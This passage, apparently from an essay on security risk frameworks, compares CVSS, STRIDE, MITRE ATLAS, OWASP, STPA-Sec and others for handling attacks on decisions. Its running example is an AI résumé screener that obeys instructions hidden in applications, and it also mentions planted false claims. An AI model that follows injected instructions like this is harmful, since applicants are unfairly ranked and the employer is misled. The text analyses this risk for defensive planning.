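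The formula has one real advantage, which is that a defense can have a negative effect. Telling models to verify their sources raised the risk from planted false claims, and the table reports this instead of assuming that every defense helps. A company could keep that feature and replace the rest with a simple estimate of loss:

Expected yearly loss = attempts × success rate × cost of each wrong decision.

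A recruiter with 10,000 applications a year might expect hidden instructions in 1% of them, roughly the rate in the study of real résumés that Barach cites. If tests showed that its model obeyed 30% of these instructions, and each wasted interview cost $200, the loss would be 100 × 0.3 × $200 = $6,000 a year. All three inputs are uncertain, but the recruiter can check them separately and see how much each one affects the estimate. The estimate leaves out the loss to better applicants who weren't interviewed. The recruiter would have to add that loss deliberately because it doesn't bear that loss itself.

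### The frameworks compared

The table compares how each framework would handle the recruiter's case without additions of the organization's own.

| Framework | Is the decision named as an asset? | Is the attacker's route identified? | Can harm be measured? | Does someone own the risk? | Does a control follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | No | Only in general terms, such as network access | Yes, for data and systems | No | No |
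| STRIDE | No | Yes, from the diagram | No | No | Yes, in general terms |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | Yes, in detail | No, it only names kinds of harm | No | Yes |
| OWASP lists | Only in examples and effects | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DISARM | No | Yes, for influence operations | Not as a loss to the organization | No | Yes, but often for someone else to apply |
| STPA-Sec | Yes, if a loss depends on it | Yes, working back from the false belief | It names losses but doesn't estimate them | Usually, because each constraint needs a controller | Yes |
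| CIA+TA scoring | Partly, through autonomy | Partly, through seven weaknesses | No, it measures attack success | No | Partly, through its deployment bands |

STPA-Sec covers the most, but it works best alongside the others. An analyst could use it to identify the unsafe hiring decision, search ATLAS and the OWASP lists for ways to cause that decision, and use the recruiter's own tests to estimate the loss. CVSS would still be useful for flaws in the servers that run the model.

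Ownership is the most common gap, partly because a public catalog can't list who works at a particular company. This gap matters a lot for decisions because responsibility for them often falls between departments. The security team may look after the servers and assume the hiring department checks the model's verdicts, while the hiring department assumes the security team has tested the model. The best owner is probably whoever can change how the company makes the decision. Here that is the head of hiring, who could require a person to read a sample of rejected CVs.

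### Should frameworks add a category for decisions?

There is a good argument for leaving the frameworks as they are. Organizations often make bad decisions, usually without an attacker. If a company buys a rival because of an optimistic forecast, few people would call that a security incident. A framework that covered every bad decision would be about management, and security engineers have no special skill at judging forecasts, job applicants or printers.

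A broad category of attacks on decisions could also do harm. A manager who bought the wrong printers would have a reason to report an attack instead of admitting a mistake. Incident reports would become less useful if they mixed break-ins with poor judgment. A company trying to protect its employees' judgment might also start to control what they read.

Attacks on decisions are a much narrower category than bad decisions, because an attack needs an attacker. A sincere forecast or an out-of-date price doesn't count as an attack. A forecast with invented sales figures does, but the law already treats that as fraud. Security engineers can test the effect of a sentence hidden in an application without judging the applicants.

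This answers the claim that the category would have no limits, but it doesn't remove the temptation to blame an attacker. Companies would need to ask for evidence, such as the misleading material itself and decision criteria written down beforehand. Intentions are often unclear at first, as they are in ordinary incidents. When a server fails, engineers may not know for days whether an intruder or a faulty disk caused it. The risk of controlling what employees read is a reason to protect particular decisions, such as large payments, rather than people's opinions in general.

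A smaller change might be enough for software. The CVSS 4.0 user guide from FIRST (2023) includes a framework for adding extra metrics. Companies that sell hiring software could agree on a metric for decisions that measures how far an irrelevant sentence moves a candidate up or down, and publish it next to the ordinary score. A flaw that scored 0.0 would still carry a warning. The Arup fraud would still have no score, but the company could require a phone call before a large transfer without one.
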